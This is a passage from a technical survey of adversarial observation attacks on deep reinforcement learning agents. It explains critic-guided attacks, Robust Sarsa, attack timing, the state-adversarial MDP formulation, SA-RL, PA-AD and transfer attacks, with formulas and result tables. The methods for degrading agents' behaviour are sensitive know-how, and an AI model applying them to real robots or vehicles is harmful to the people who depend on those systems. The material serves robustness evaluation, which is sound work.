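A version without a gradient adds random noise to the observation several times and applies the same Q-value check. The test tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. The gradient version did the most damage, followed by random sampling. Both beat the attack on the preferred action and a gradient descent that took as many steps as they took samples but used its final point without checking it. On these tasks, checking the Q-value seems to have mattered more than following the gradient. But the tasks have only four and two inputs, so a few random samples cover most directions. With an Atari agent's 28,224 inputs, random sampling would seldom find a harmful change.

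### Keeping the true state fixed

A DDPG agent's actions are continuous, so the attacker works directly with the actor's output π(s) and the critic's estimate Q(s,a). Let s₀ be the true state and ŝ the false observation. Pattanaik and colleagues used the gradient of Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), which has two terms:

∂Q/∂s + ∂Q/∂a · ∂π/∂s

The term ∂Q/∂s measures how much worse off the agent would be if it really were in a slightly different state. An observation attack does not move the agent, so this part of the loss never occurs. Zhang and colleagues corrected the attack by holding the state inside Q fixed, so that only the action depends on the false observation. The attacker then looks for the ŝ within the budget that minimises

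Q(s₀, π(ŝ))

The gradient is now ∂Q/∂a · ∂π/∂s, with ∂Q/∂a computed at the true state s₀. Zhang and colleagues found this form more successful. They note that Pattanaik and colleagues correctly ranked candidate observations by Q(s₀, π(ŝ)), so the error affected only the direction of the search.

A simple example shows why the direction matters. A robot drives along a corridor with a wall on its right, and it should stay on a line at offset 0. Positive offsets lie to the right. The robot is on the line, and the attacker can shift its reading by up to 0.1. It steers by a = −2ŝ, so a reading to the right of the line makes it steer left. In the true state, steering towards the wall costs five times as much as steering away from it:

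Q(0, a) = −a² for a ≤ 0 (away from the wall)

Q(0, a) = −5a² for a > 0 (towards the wall)

| Reading shown to the robot | Steering | Q in the true state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 0 | 0 |
| +0.1 | −0.2, away from the wall | −0.04 |
| −0.1 | +0.2, towards the wall | −0.2 |

Of the permitted readings, +0.1 has the lowest V, because a robot at that offset would be closest to the wall. An attacker who minimises V(ŝ) therefore shows the robot +0.1. The robot then steers away from a wall it has not approached and loses 0.04. A reading of −0.1 has a higher V, but it would make the robot steer towards the wall and lose 0.2.

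The uncorrected DDPG gradient leads to the same mistake. For a deterministic actor, Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)) equals V(ŝ), so descending its gradient minimises V. In the corridor, every candidate would then lie between 0 and +0.1. Ranking them by their Q-value in the true state would select +0.1, the most harmful of them, but the attacker would never test −0.1.

The corrected objective has zero gradient at ŝ = 0, because the robot does not steer there and Q(0, a) is flat at a = 0. The gradient can also be close to zero for a DDPG actor, because training moves its output towards the action that the critic rates highest, where Q has no slope. As with MAD, a random start avoids the zero gradient, but the search then leads to +0.1 or −0.1, depending on whether it starts slightly to the right or left of the line. The attacker should therefore try several starts and keep the observation with the lowest Q(s₀,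 π(ŝ)).

### Minimising V in practice

PPO learns V and no Q, so minimising V(ŝ) is the obvious way to adapt a critic attack to it. Zhang and colleagues included this version in their comparison of attacks on ordinary PPO agents, while explaining why it does not fit the problem. Each row shows one agent's average reward over 50 episodes:

| Task | Natural | Random noise | Minimising V | MAD | Robust Sarsa |
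|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

On Walker2d, minimising V reduced the agent's reward by less than 1 per cent, which is less than random noise did. On Humanoid, the average reward was slightly higher than without an attack. On Hopper, however, the attack removed 43 per cent of the reward. The attack minimises the wrong quantity, but it still changes the agent's actions, and Hopper's one-legged robot may be less able to recover from wrong actions.

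Robust Sarsa, a critic attack that uses a specially trained Q-function, removed 80 per cent of the Walker2d agent's reward. Random noise, V-minimisation and MAD each removed at most about 3 per cent, so a tester who used only those three attacks would have judged the agent robust.

Researchers still minimise V when they attack agents built on world models, which are learned models of how the environment changes. DreamerV3, one such agent, combines each camera image with a memory of earlier ones to form an internal state, which feeds both the actor and the critic. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) search for perturbations that lower the critic's estimate, and acknowledge that this causes bad actions only indirectly. They first run PGD against the critic on an ordinary episode and extract the 32 main directions of the resulting perturbations. During the attack, they adjust only the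 strengths of these 32 directions, rather than all 12,288 inputs in an image, and smooth those strengths over time.

On a simulated walking task with a budget of 24 grey levels, the attack cut a reward of 952 by 26 per cent, while MAD cut it by 2 per cent. A single fixed pattern added to every frame cut it by 23 per cent. Much of the attack's advantage over MAD may therefore come from keeping the perturbation steady from frame to frame, which matters for an agent with a memory, and less of it from the critic.

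Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, tested four agents of this family on 20 control tasks using five attack losses, one of which lowers the value estimate. They report that attacks on the value estimate can do as much damage as direct attacks on the policy. The shared internal state may explain this. A perturbation that changes it enough to distort the value is likely to shift the actions too, and the memory carries the distortion into later steps.

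### Training a critic for the attack

Zhang and colleagues introduced Robust Sarsa to learn the Q function that PPO lacks. The victim's policy is fixed, so the attacker can run it in the environment, record the transitions and learn Q for that policy. The method also works for an attacker who has stolen a deployed actor without its critic, if they have a simulator to run it in. They still need the actor's weights, because the gradient of Q(s₀, π(ŝ)) passes through the actor.

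Sarsa is an older learning rule whose name lists what each record contains: state, action, reward, next state, next action. With s′ for the next state and a′ for the next action, the attacker trains a network to minimise

Σ [r + γ·Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]² + λ·Σ max_â [Q(s,â) − Q(s,a)]²

The first sum measures how far the estimates violate the Bellman equation. The second penalises a Q function that changes sharply when the action changes slightly. Its â ranges over all actions close to the recorded one, for example within 0.05 if the actions run from 0 to 1. The exact maximum is hard to compute, so Zhang and colleagues minimise an upper bound on it. They widen the range of â gradually during training.

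The penalty matters because the records mostly contain actions close to those the policy prefers. For other actions, the network must extrapolate, and its estimate may have dips that the true Q does not. A false dip near the normal action would lead the attack to make a tiny change in steering that doesn't reduce the agent's reward. The penalty smooths out such dips. If λ is too large, however, the estimated Q becomes too flat to guide the attack, so Zhang and colleagues train critics with several values of λ and report the attack that lowers the reward most.

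Zhang and colleagues also ran the attack without the penalty. It did less harm on Walker2d, where the agent's reward was 2,225 instead of 914, and on Hopper, where it was 2,757 instead of 779. The Hopper comparison is less certain because they list its budget as 0.05, but the figure of 779 comes from their main experiment, where the budget was 0.075. On Humanoid, the attack did more harm without the penalty, with a reward of 716 instead of 1,036.

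The reward of 716 is also lower than the 884 reported for the best attack on this Humanoid agent. That attack lowers Q and increases the change in action at the same time. Even a careful comparison of several attacks therefore overstated how much reward the agent could get against a strong attacker.

Robust Sarsa had the advantage of a larger search in the comparison on PPO agents. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) reports that Zhang and colleagues trained Robust Sarsa's critic with 30 settings, while the V-minimising attack used the one critic left over from training. Part of the gap between the two attacks therefore reflects the extra search. The 2021 study treats such a search as part of a proper test, and it runs hundreds of adversaries against each agent and judges the agent by the strongest.

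DDPG agents already have a Q function, which allows a direct comparison between the critic from training and a new one. Zhang and colleagues attacked ordinary DDPG agents with both:

| Task | Natural | Critic from training | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,487 | 187 | 336 |
| Hopper | 3,302 | 2,504 | 606 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −24.4 | −21.7 |
| Walker2d | 1,870 | 1,301 | 959 |

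The new critic did more harm on three tasks and the old one did more on Ant and Reacher, so an attacker who has both should try both. The choice of attack can determine whether it works at all. On Inverted Pendulum, in which the agent balances a pole, only Robust Sarsa by itself lowered the agent's score. The agent kept its full 1,000 points under random noise, MAD, the training critic, a new critic without the penalty, and the combination of Robust Sarsa and MAD.

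### Critics learned from a fixed data set

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from recorded data. Its critic must estimate the values of actions missing from the data, and no new experience corrects its errors. Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Robust Policy* that such critics are unreliable guides for an attacker. They compared each agent's own critic with a new one trained with the Robust Sarsa loss on 10,000 steps of the agent's behaviour in the test environment.

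They trained agents on a walking task with three offline algorithms. On their scale, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert:

| Algorithm | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Own critic | New critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 73.5 | 73.0 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 48.2 |
| CQL | 55.8 | 54.9 | 42.9 | 36.7 | 13.8 |
| BCQ | 49.8 | 48.7 | 41.8 | 17.2 | 16.1 |

Only the results for CQL (conservative Q-learning) clearly support the argument. CQL's training lowers the values of actions outside the data to keep the agent from choosing them. An attacker using the agent's own critic may therefore target actions that are unfamiliar but not especially harmful. Attacks using the two critics did about equal damage to BCQ, while attacks using the agent's own critic did slightly more damage to TD3+BC. With all three algorithms, attacks using either critic did more damage than MAD, so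 using even an imperfect estimate of reward worked better than using none.

On average across three tasks, TD3+BC lost 18 per cent of its score to random noise, 39 per cent to MAD, 57 per cent to attacks guided by its own critic and 63 per cent to attacks guided by the new critic. Results varied widely between runs. With one of the Hopper data sets, the agents scored an average of 54 when the new critic guided the attack, with a standard deviation of 45 across five runs. They scored 25 when their own critics guided it, with a standard deviation of 10. The sample of 10,000 steps may have been too small to produce a good critic every time.

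### Reading the worst action from the policy

An attacker who has the actor but no environment cannot train a critic. Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, argues that the policy itself is enough if it is close to optimal. Wang first defines the best perturbation δ for a single step as the one that minimises the expected action value:

Σ_a π(a|s+δ)·Q(s,a)

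As in the correction by Zhang and colleagues, the perturbation affects only the policy, and Q keeps the true state.

This objective can lead to a different perturbation from the worst-action attack. Suppose one perturbation makes the car steer left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. Its expected action value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Another makes the car go straight with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1, for an expected value of 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.71. The worst-action attack selects the first because it gives steering right a probability of 0.3, although the second results in a much lower expected value.

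Wang then removes Q from the formula. Take a policy that earns the most reward possible while keeping a minimum amount of randomness in each state, and suppose that it gives every action some probability. Wang proves that its probabilities follow a softmax of the action values:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/μ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/μ)

The positive number μ depends on the state and shrinks towards zero as the policy becomes less random. Taking logarithms shows that log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a)/μ plus a constant. The attacker can therefore replace Q(s,a) with log π(a|s) and maximise the cross-entropy between the perturbed and the normal policy:

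−Σ_a π(a|s+δ)·log π(a|s)

With μ = 1, the logarithms of the car's probabilities for left, straight and right are about 0, −8.1 and −10, which match each action's Q-value minus the highest Q-value. An attacker who saw only the probabilities could work out that steering right is the most harmful action and how much worse it is than the others. As the policy becomes deterministic, Wang's attack turns into the worst-action attack.

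Real policies may not satisfy the theorem's condition. Pong's two "up" actions have equal Q-values, so the theorem requires them to have equal probabilities. But an agent trained only for reward gets the same reward however it divides probability between them. If it gives one a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.001, Wang's formula wrongly rates the second as much worse than the first. Algorithms that reward randomness during training, such as SAC, should come closer to the condition.

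In Wang's experiments on Atari games, the cross-entropy attack and the worst-action attack did similar damage to ordinary PPO agents, and both did more than the attack on the preferred action. But Wang identified the worst action from the policy's own probabilities, so these results do not show whether the policy's least likely actions are the most harmful. A comparison with a separately learned Q would test this.

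### What Q assumes about later steps

Value estimates can also help an attacker decide when to attack or how large a perturbation to use. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* uses them for defense, training a critic that takes perturbation size as an extra input. During training, this critic helps choose perturbations weak enough that the agent can still earn a set share of the reward that the worst attack would take away.

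An ordinary Q function estimates the value of an action when the agent follows its normal policy afterward. If a car steers the wrong way in the middle of its lane, the estimate therefore includes the later correction. An attacker who perturbs every observation can prevent that correction, and the car may leave its lane through a series of errors that each looked almost harmless. *SEBA* (2025) trains a critic whose estimates include the effects of later perturbations. The attacker runs the victim on perturbed images, without access to its weights, and learns action values from the rewards that follow.

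## How much stronger is an attack planned over a whole episode?

The attacks described so far choose each perturbation separately. FGSM and MAD consider only the network's current output, and a critic attack assumes that the victim will act normally from the next step on. But an attacker can perturb every observation in an episode, and the most harmful perturbation at one step may steer the victim away from states where later perturbations would do far more harm.

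Suppose a delivery robot comes to a fork where it can take a detour or a bridge. The detour always earns a reward of 6. The bridge earns 10 if the robot gets across and 0 if it slips off. On the bridge, the robot takes the right step with probability 0.9, so the bridge is worth 9 on average. At the fork, it chooses the bridge with probability 0.8. Without an attack, it earns 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.4 on average.

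Now let an attacker shift these probabilities by up to 0.2 at the fork and up to 0.5 on the bridge. On the bridge, the attacker lowers the chance of the right step to 0.4, which cuts the expected reward there to 4. The total then depends on what the attacker does at the fork:

| Attacker's choice at the fork | Probability of taking the bridge | Robot's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the preferred action | 0.6 | 4.8 |
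| Do nothing | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Push the robot towards the bridge | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Suppose a robot can cross a bridge or take a detour. It prefers the bridge because the ordinary Q-values are 9 for the bridge and 6 for the detour, but the bridge is worth only 4 when an attacker is waiting. The attacker therefore gains most by making the robot more likely to choose the bridge. Suppressing the preferred action pushes the robot toward the detour, as does a critic attack based on the ordinary Q-values, and this does less harm than leaving the robot alone.

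In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) use small decision problems of this kind to prove that four common attacks can fail to find the optimal adversary. The four attacks are suppressing the preferred action, promoting the worst action, minimising Q, and MAD.

### Choosing when to attack

Researchers first took account of time in order to perturb fewer frames, which makes an attack easier to carry out and harder to detect. Kos and Song tried three schedules on their A3C Pong agent, using FGSM with a budget of 0.001:

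- They perturbed every tenth frame and left the others alone, which was not very effective.
- They computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and added the same one to the nine frames in between. This worked as well as computing a new one for every frame.
- They perturbed a frame only when the critic's estimate of V for the original frame was above 1.4.

The value-guided schedule did much more harm than the blind schedule, which perturbed every tenth frame, even though it used about 120 perturbations per episode and the blind one about 125. The A3C agent does not use its critic when it plays, but an attacker can use the critic to find the moments when the agent is about to win a point.

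A high value is a less reliable signal in other tasks. The car in the earlier example has V = 10 both in the middle of its lane and near the right-hand line, although a single wrong step is costly only near the line. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked instead at how strongly the victim prefers one action to another:

c(s) = max_a π(a|s) − min_a π(a|s)

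For a DQN, a softmax first turns the Q-values into probabilities. The attacker perturbs the observation only when c(s) reaches a threshold β. For the car near the line, c is about 0.9996, while in the middle of the lane, where the Q-values are nearly equal, it is close to zero. This rule is a shortcut for an exact search, which is impractical because an episode of L steps offers 2^L ways to choose which steps to attack, and each successful attack changes the observations that follow.

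When Lin and colleagues do attack, they try to make the victim take its least preferred action. They use the Carlini–Wagner method and keep the largest pixel change below 0.007. They tested DQN and A3C agents on five Atari games at several thresholds. The lowest attack rate that did as much damage as attacking at every step averaged 25 per cent of the steps.

Good timing can also reduce how much a short-sighted attack undermines itself. In the delivery example, c is 0.6 at the fork and 0.8 on the bridge. An attacker with a threshold of 0.7 attacks only on the bridge and leaves the robot with 4.4, while one who suppresses the preferred action at both places leaves it with 4.8. Reducing this to 4.0 takes a plan, because the attacker has to push the robot towards the bridge before attacking there.

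Lin and colleagues also built an attack that plans. Their "enchanting attack" tries to bring the victim to a state of the attacker's choosing after H steps:

1. The attacker trains a network to predict the frame that would follow a given sequence of actions. This needs no information about the victim.
2. The attacker samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final frames are closest to the target, and uses them to sample better sequences over several rounds.
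3. The attacker perturbs the current observation so that the victim takes the first action of the best sequence.
4. After the victim has moved, the attacker plans again from the new state, in case the perturbation failed.

In three of the five games, the victim reached the target more than 70 per cent of the time when the target was up to 40 steps away. The attack was less successful in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate. Lin and colleagues generated each target by playing H random actions from the starting point, so the game could reach it within H steps. They measured whether the victim reached the target, but reaching a randomly chosen target does not necessarily reduce the victim's reward.

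### The attacker's own decision problem

Zhang and colleagues model observation attacks as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), in which B(s) is the set of false observations permitted in state s. The optimal adversary is the rule for choosing false observations that gives the victim the lowest possible value in every state.

To find it, hold the victim's policy π fixed and look at the task from the attacker's side. In state s, the attacker shows the victim a false observation ŝ. The victim draws an action from π(a|ŝ), and the world moves to s′. The attacker can treat both events as a single transition, with probability

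p̂(s′|s,ŝ) = Σ_a π(a|ŝ)·p(s′|s,a)

The attacker receives −r whenever the victim receives a reward r. If the attacker shows the victim an observation outside B(s), it receives a penalty so large that the best attacker never does this. The attacker therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which the false observations are the actions and the victim is part of the environment.

An agent in such a process does best by choosing, in each state, the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. Writing that rule down for the attacker and reversing the signs gives the Bellman equation for the victim's value under the optimal adversary:

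Ṽ*(s) = min_{ŝ∈B(s)} Σ_a π(a|ŝ) · Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) · [R(s,a,s′) + γ·Ṽ*(s′)]

By the standard theory, an optimal adversary exists, and it can act without randomising and knowing only the current state. If there are few states and the attacker knows every probability and reward, they can start from any guess for Ṽ* and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ.

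In the equation, the inner sum over s′ is the value of action a if the attacker keeps attacking, written Q̃*(s,a). The optimal adversary minimises Σ_a π(a|ŝ)·Q̃*(s,a). The error in a critic attack is that it minimises the same expression with the ordinary Q in place of Q̃*. For the bridge, Q is 9 and Q̃* is 4.

An attacker can try to learn Q̃* directly. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) does so for an attacker who alters the victim's actions rather than its observations. While gathering experience, the attacker applies the change that is most harmful under the current estimate of Q̃*. The learned values therefore include the effects of later attacks.

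The attacker's problem reduces to an ordinary decision process only when the victim's weights are fixed and its action depends on the current observation alone. If the victim has a memory, the attacker's state must include the contents of that memory. Designing a robust policy is harder than attacking one, since a policy that is best in every state may not exist. Researchers still test agents with the fixed-victim formulation. For example, *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) freezes a defended agent and trains a DQN to attack it.

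### A worked case with three states

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the equation with three states, S1, S2 and S3, and two actions. The agent can stay where it is or move to the next state, and S3 leads back to S1. The discount factor is 0.99.

| True state | Reward for staying | Reward for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0 | 1 |
| S2 | 1 | 0 |
| S3 | 1 | 0 |

The best policy leaves S1 and stays in S2 or S3. It earns 1 at every step, so its value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in every state.

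Now suppose the attacker may show any state in place of any other. When the agent is in S1, the attacker shows it S2, and the agent stays and earns nothing. In S2, the attacker shows S1, and the agent moves to S3 for no reward. In S3, the attacker again shows S1, and the agent moves to S1, where it stays forever. The value of the policy falls from 100 to 0 in every state.

The Bellman equation gives the same answer. If the initial estimate is 100 in every state, the first pass reduces it to 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99, because the attacker can cause the unrewarded action in each state. The second pass gives 98.01, and after 459 passes the estimate is below 1.

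An agent that tosses a coin in every state earns 0.5 per step on average, for a value of 50. The attacker cannot reduce this value because the agent's actions do not depend on its observations. The best policy is vulnerable because it relies on telling the states apart. This example has no neural network, so the vulnerability does not come from network errors, and a more accurate network would not remove it.

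Planning gains the attacker nothing in this example, because causing the wrong action at each step already does the most damage possible. Planning helps slightly on a larger grid. In *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Russo and Proutiere (2019) used a six-by-six grid in which the agent loses 1 for every step until it reaches one of two opposite corners. The attacker could shift the agent's observed position by one cell. Of the 34 starting cells outside the two corners, the optimal attack kept the agent from ever reaching a corner from 27, the worst-action attack from 26, and suppression of the preferred action from only 10. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing which action to cause, and planning further ahead added one starting cell.

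### Learning the attack by trial and error

An attacker can rarely solve the Bellman equation exactly, because most tasks have too many states and the attacker may not know the transition probabilities. They can still train their own agent on the attack problem, as Russo and Proutiere did with DDPG. The attacking network takes the true state as input and outputs a perturbation, which a final layer shrinks to fit the budget. The attacker must observe the states and the victim's rewards but does not need the victim's weights.

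They compared the learned attack with the gradient attack of Pattanaik and colleagues, which aims for the worst action. The table gives the average loss of return at a budget of 0.05, for the victim that the attacker trained against:

| Task | Victim | Gradient attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, discrete actions | DQN | 14.5% | 49.9% |
| CartPole | DQN | 6.3% | 16.5% |
| MountainCar, continuous actions | DDPG | 1.0% | 10.4% |
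| LunarLander, continuous actions | DDPG | none (0.4% gain) | 17.9% |

The learned attack did more damage in all four tasks, and the gradient attack barely affected the agents with continuous actions.

The victim's weights can still speed up the attacker's learning. In another experiment on discrete MountainCar, Russo and Proutiere sometimes replaced the attacker's random exploration with steps along the victim's gradient. The victim scored −103 without an attack, −135 under a gradient attack, −163 under an attacker that explored at random, and −174 under one that also used gradients. They found the benefit depended heavily on the settings.

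Images are much harder for a learned attacker because each perturbation contains thousands of numbers. For Pong, Russo and Proutiere avoided this by describing the screen with four numbers, two for the ball's position and one for the height of each paddle. At each step, the attacker could change one of the four by a single pixel. After the attacker had trained for 500 episodes, the DQN victim's score had fallen from the maximum to about −20. The attack moves an object by a whole pixel, so it survives the rounding to 8 bits that would erase a perturbation of 0.001. But it works only because an expert can summarise a Pong screen in four numbers, which isn't possible for a street scene.

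*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* applied the same idea to larger simulated robots. Later papers call this attack SA-RL. It trains the attacker with PPO:

1. The attacking network reads the true state s and outputs a perturbation Δ.
2. The program clips s + Δ to the permitted set B(s) and shows the result to the victim.
3. The victim acts and receives a reward r.
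4. The attacker records a reward of −r, and PPO updates the attacking network.

On Ant, a four-legged robot that has to move forward, an ordinary PPO agent scored 5,687 without an attack. Robust Sarsa, the strongest earlier attack, cut this to 268, and SA-RL cut it to −872. Robust Sarsa made the robot stop, while SA-RL made it walk the wrong way. The same happened on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, where the score fell from 7,117 to 489 under Robust Sarsa and to −660 under SA-RL.

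Each SA-RL score is the lowest that any of 100 to 200 trained attackers achieved. Such a search takes a lot of computation, and so does training an attacker as part of a defence. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) points out that training an agent and its attacker in turn takes twice as many interactions with the environment.

### PA-AD: choose the action, then find the input

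SA-RL has to learn both which action would harm the victim and which perturbation would cause that action. An attacker with the victim's weights can calculate the perturbation with a gradient, so it only needs to learn which action to cause. Sun and colleagues used this approach in PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director). Its "director" is a learned policy that chooses how the victim's behaviour should change. Its "actor" is a gradient calculation that finds an input to produce that change, and is unrelated to the victim's actor network.

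The division works because a false observation affects the victim's reward only through the action probabilities it produces, so two very different images do the same harm if they produce the same probabilities. The director can therefore search over changes to the policy, which are far fewer than changes to the image. In Pong, the director chooses among six actions, while SA-RL has to set 28,224 pixel values.

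For a victim that always takes its top-rated action, such as a DQN, each step runs as follows:

1. The director reads the true state and names a target action.
2. The actor looks for the permitted observation that raises the target's probability furthest above that of every other action.
3. The victim acts on this observation and receives a reward r.
4. The director receives −r and updates its policy.

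In the earlier example, the director would learn to name the bridge at the fork, then the wrong step on the bridge. It would also learn which actions the actor can bring about within the budget, and so avoid naming unreachable ones, which the worst-action attack can select.

When the victim chooses at random from its action probabilities, the director instead outputs a direction, such as "more left, less right", and the actor moves the probabilities as far in that direction as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues prove that always shifting as far as possible can still be optimal, because if shifting probability in one direction lowers the victim's return, shifting it further never raises the return again. With continuous actions, the director outputs a target, such as a set of joint torques, and the actor brings the victim's output as close to it as possible.

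### What planning added in the experiments

Sun and colleagues tested the attacks on ordinary DQN agents and averaged the score over 1,000 episodes. "Suppression" uses one FGSM step to lower the probability of the agent's preferred action, and "worst-Q" tries to make the agent choose the action with the lowest Q-value.

| Game | ε | Natural | Random noise | Suppression | Worst-Q | MAD | SA-RL | PA-AD |
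|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | 14 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 22 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 5,718 | 8,152 | 2,304 |

In Pong, PA-AD reduced the agent's score to the minimum with a perturbation budget of about a twentieth of one grey level, a change that rounding to 8 bits would erase. PA-AD's actor and the suppression attack both used a single FGSM step, so PA-AD's extra damage probably came from a better choice of action rather than a better search for the input.

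Of the two short-sighted attacks, suppression was far more harmful in Pong, but worst-Q was more harmful in RoadRunner. In Pong, the attacker may seldom be able to cause the worst action with such a small budget, whereas suppression succeeds if the agent takes any action other than its preferred one. In RoadRunner, many of the alternatives may be nearly as good as the preferred action, so suppressing it does less harm. Scores under worst-Q in RoadRunner had a standard deviation of 12,331 across episodes, but an average over 1,000 episodes is still accurate to within several hundred points.

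SA-RL did no better than random noise in Freeway and hardly better in the other three games. Sun and colleagues trained it for 5 million frames, the same as PA-AD. Unlimited training might have produced a strong attacker, but within this limit SA-RL did not learn to use its thousands of outputs.

PA-AD was not always much stronger than simpler attacks. On Seaquest, suppression with momentum brought the DQN agent down to 2,337, almost the same as PA-AD's 2,304. Against a Pong agent trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, suppression with momentum reached −11 and PA-AD reached −13.

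With robots, the inputs are much smaller and SA-RL is a serious competitor. These are the average scores of ordinary PPO agents over 50 episodes:

| Task | Inputs | Natural | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
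| Ant | 111 | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

PA-AD's advantage was greatest on Ant, which has by far the most inputs. SA-RL did better on HalfCheetah, where it may have benefited from a larger search, since its scores are the best of 100 to 200 attackers and PA-AD's are the best of 50. But PA-AD had more information, because its actor needs the victim's weights and SA-RL does not.

PA-AD also starts out stronger than SA-RL. Its actor pushes the victim's output as far as it can in whatever direction the director picks, so even an untrained PA-AD does about as much harm as MAD, whereas an untrained SA-RL attacker produces little more than random noise. Training on Ant for the same number of steps took 3.8 hours with PA-AD and 4.9 hours with SA-RL.

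### What "optimal" means

Sun and colleagues call an attack's formulation optimal if every exact solution to its training problem is an optimal adversary. By this definition, SA-RL and PA-AD have optimal formulations, but suppression, worst-Q and MAD do not. The guarantee applies to one fixed victim, one set of permitted observations and the expected discounted return. It also assumes that training finds the exact solution, which deep reinforcement learning may not do. For this reason, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* puts "optimal" in quotation marks when referring to the trained attacker.

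In MountainCar, where the lowest possible score is −200, Sun and colleagues found that the victim scored −128 under SA-RL and −199.45 under PA-AD after the two attackers had equal training. SA-RL's training objective was correct, but its attacker did not find the best attack. The victim's reward in this task gives a learner little guidance, and SA-RL had to explore many perturbations that barely changed the victim's actions. On CartPole, which has four inputs and two actions, both attackers did equally well.

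Success also depends heavily on the training settings. On Walker2d, Sun and colleagues trained both kinds of attacker, SA-RL and PA-AD, with 216 combinations of settings each. Only one SA-RL attacker brought the victim's score below 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to its score without an attack. About a fifth of the PA-AD attackers brought it below 2,000. Someone who trained only one attacker of either kind would most likely have concluded that the agent was robust.

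PA-AD's actor is another source of error because it takes one gradient step, while the theory requires the best permitted input. For victims that choose actions at random, the actor also replaces the strict requirement on direction with an objective that rewards the size of the change and its agreement with the director's choice. Sun and colleagues varied the weight on agreement from 0.2 to 5, and the victim's score on Ant stayed between −2,239 and −2,597. They argue that the size of the learning problem matters more than these approximations, and SA-RL's results on Atari support this.

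*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a 2024 attack that exploited correlations between time steps to do further damage to robust policies. If the victim has no memory and the permitted perturbations are the same, no such attack can beat the optimal adversary, which needs only the current state to do the most harm possible. Any advantage over a trained SA-RL or PA-AD attacker would then mean that attacker's training had stopped short of the optimum.

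The score under a trained attacker is therefore only an upper estimate of the worst-case score, unless it reaches the lowest possible score, as in Pong and RoadRunner. Ant has no known minimum, and its score under the strongest known attack fell from 268 to −872 and then to −2,580 with the same agent and budget. A better attacker might lower it again. PA-AD also reduced the scores of several defended agents well below their scores under SA-RL.

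## What can an attacker do without the network's weights?

PA-AD needs the victim's weights. SA-RL works without them, but the attacker must train against the victim for many episodes and see the reward at every step. A company that sells driverless cars is unlikely to publish its driving policy or lend out a car for practice attacks. An attacker without such access can compute the gradient on a different network, or query the victim and work without an exact gradient.

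### Perturbations that transfer

The least demanding method requires no interaction with the victim before the attack. The attacker trains another agent on the same task, computes a perturbation for that agent, and shows the perturbed observation to the victim. Perturbations that fool one image classifier often fool others, a property called transferability. Huang and colleagues point out that agents might have lacked this property, because an agent's own choices determine which states it sees during training, so two agents could learn quite different features for the same task.

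In the linear model, an imperfect copy of the victim's network can be enough because FGSM uses only the sign of each weight. Suppose all weights have the same size and the attacker's network agrees with the victim's on 60 per cent of the signs. Those coordinates push the score in the harmful direction and the other 40 per cent push it back, which leaves a fifth of the full effect. In the Atari example, the full effect was 0.28, so the transferred perturbation moves the score by 0.056. Random signs would typically move it by 0.0017, about a thirtieth as much. With Walker2d's 17 inputs, the same agreement is no better than random signs. It moves the score by 3.4 times the effect of a single input, while random signs typically move it by about 4 times that effect. By this reasoning, transfer should work better on images than on short lists of sensor readings.

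Huang and colleagues computed FGSM perturbations on other agents and used them against the victim. The attack was weaker than one using the victim's own weights when the other agent had been trained with the same algorithm from different random starting weights, and weaker still when it had been trained with a different algorithm. Perturbations from a different algorithm still significantly lowered the score in most games, especially at larger budgets. However, all the agents shared one architecture, so even those trained with a different algorithm were fairly similar to the victim.

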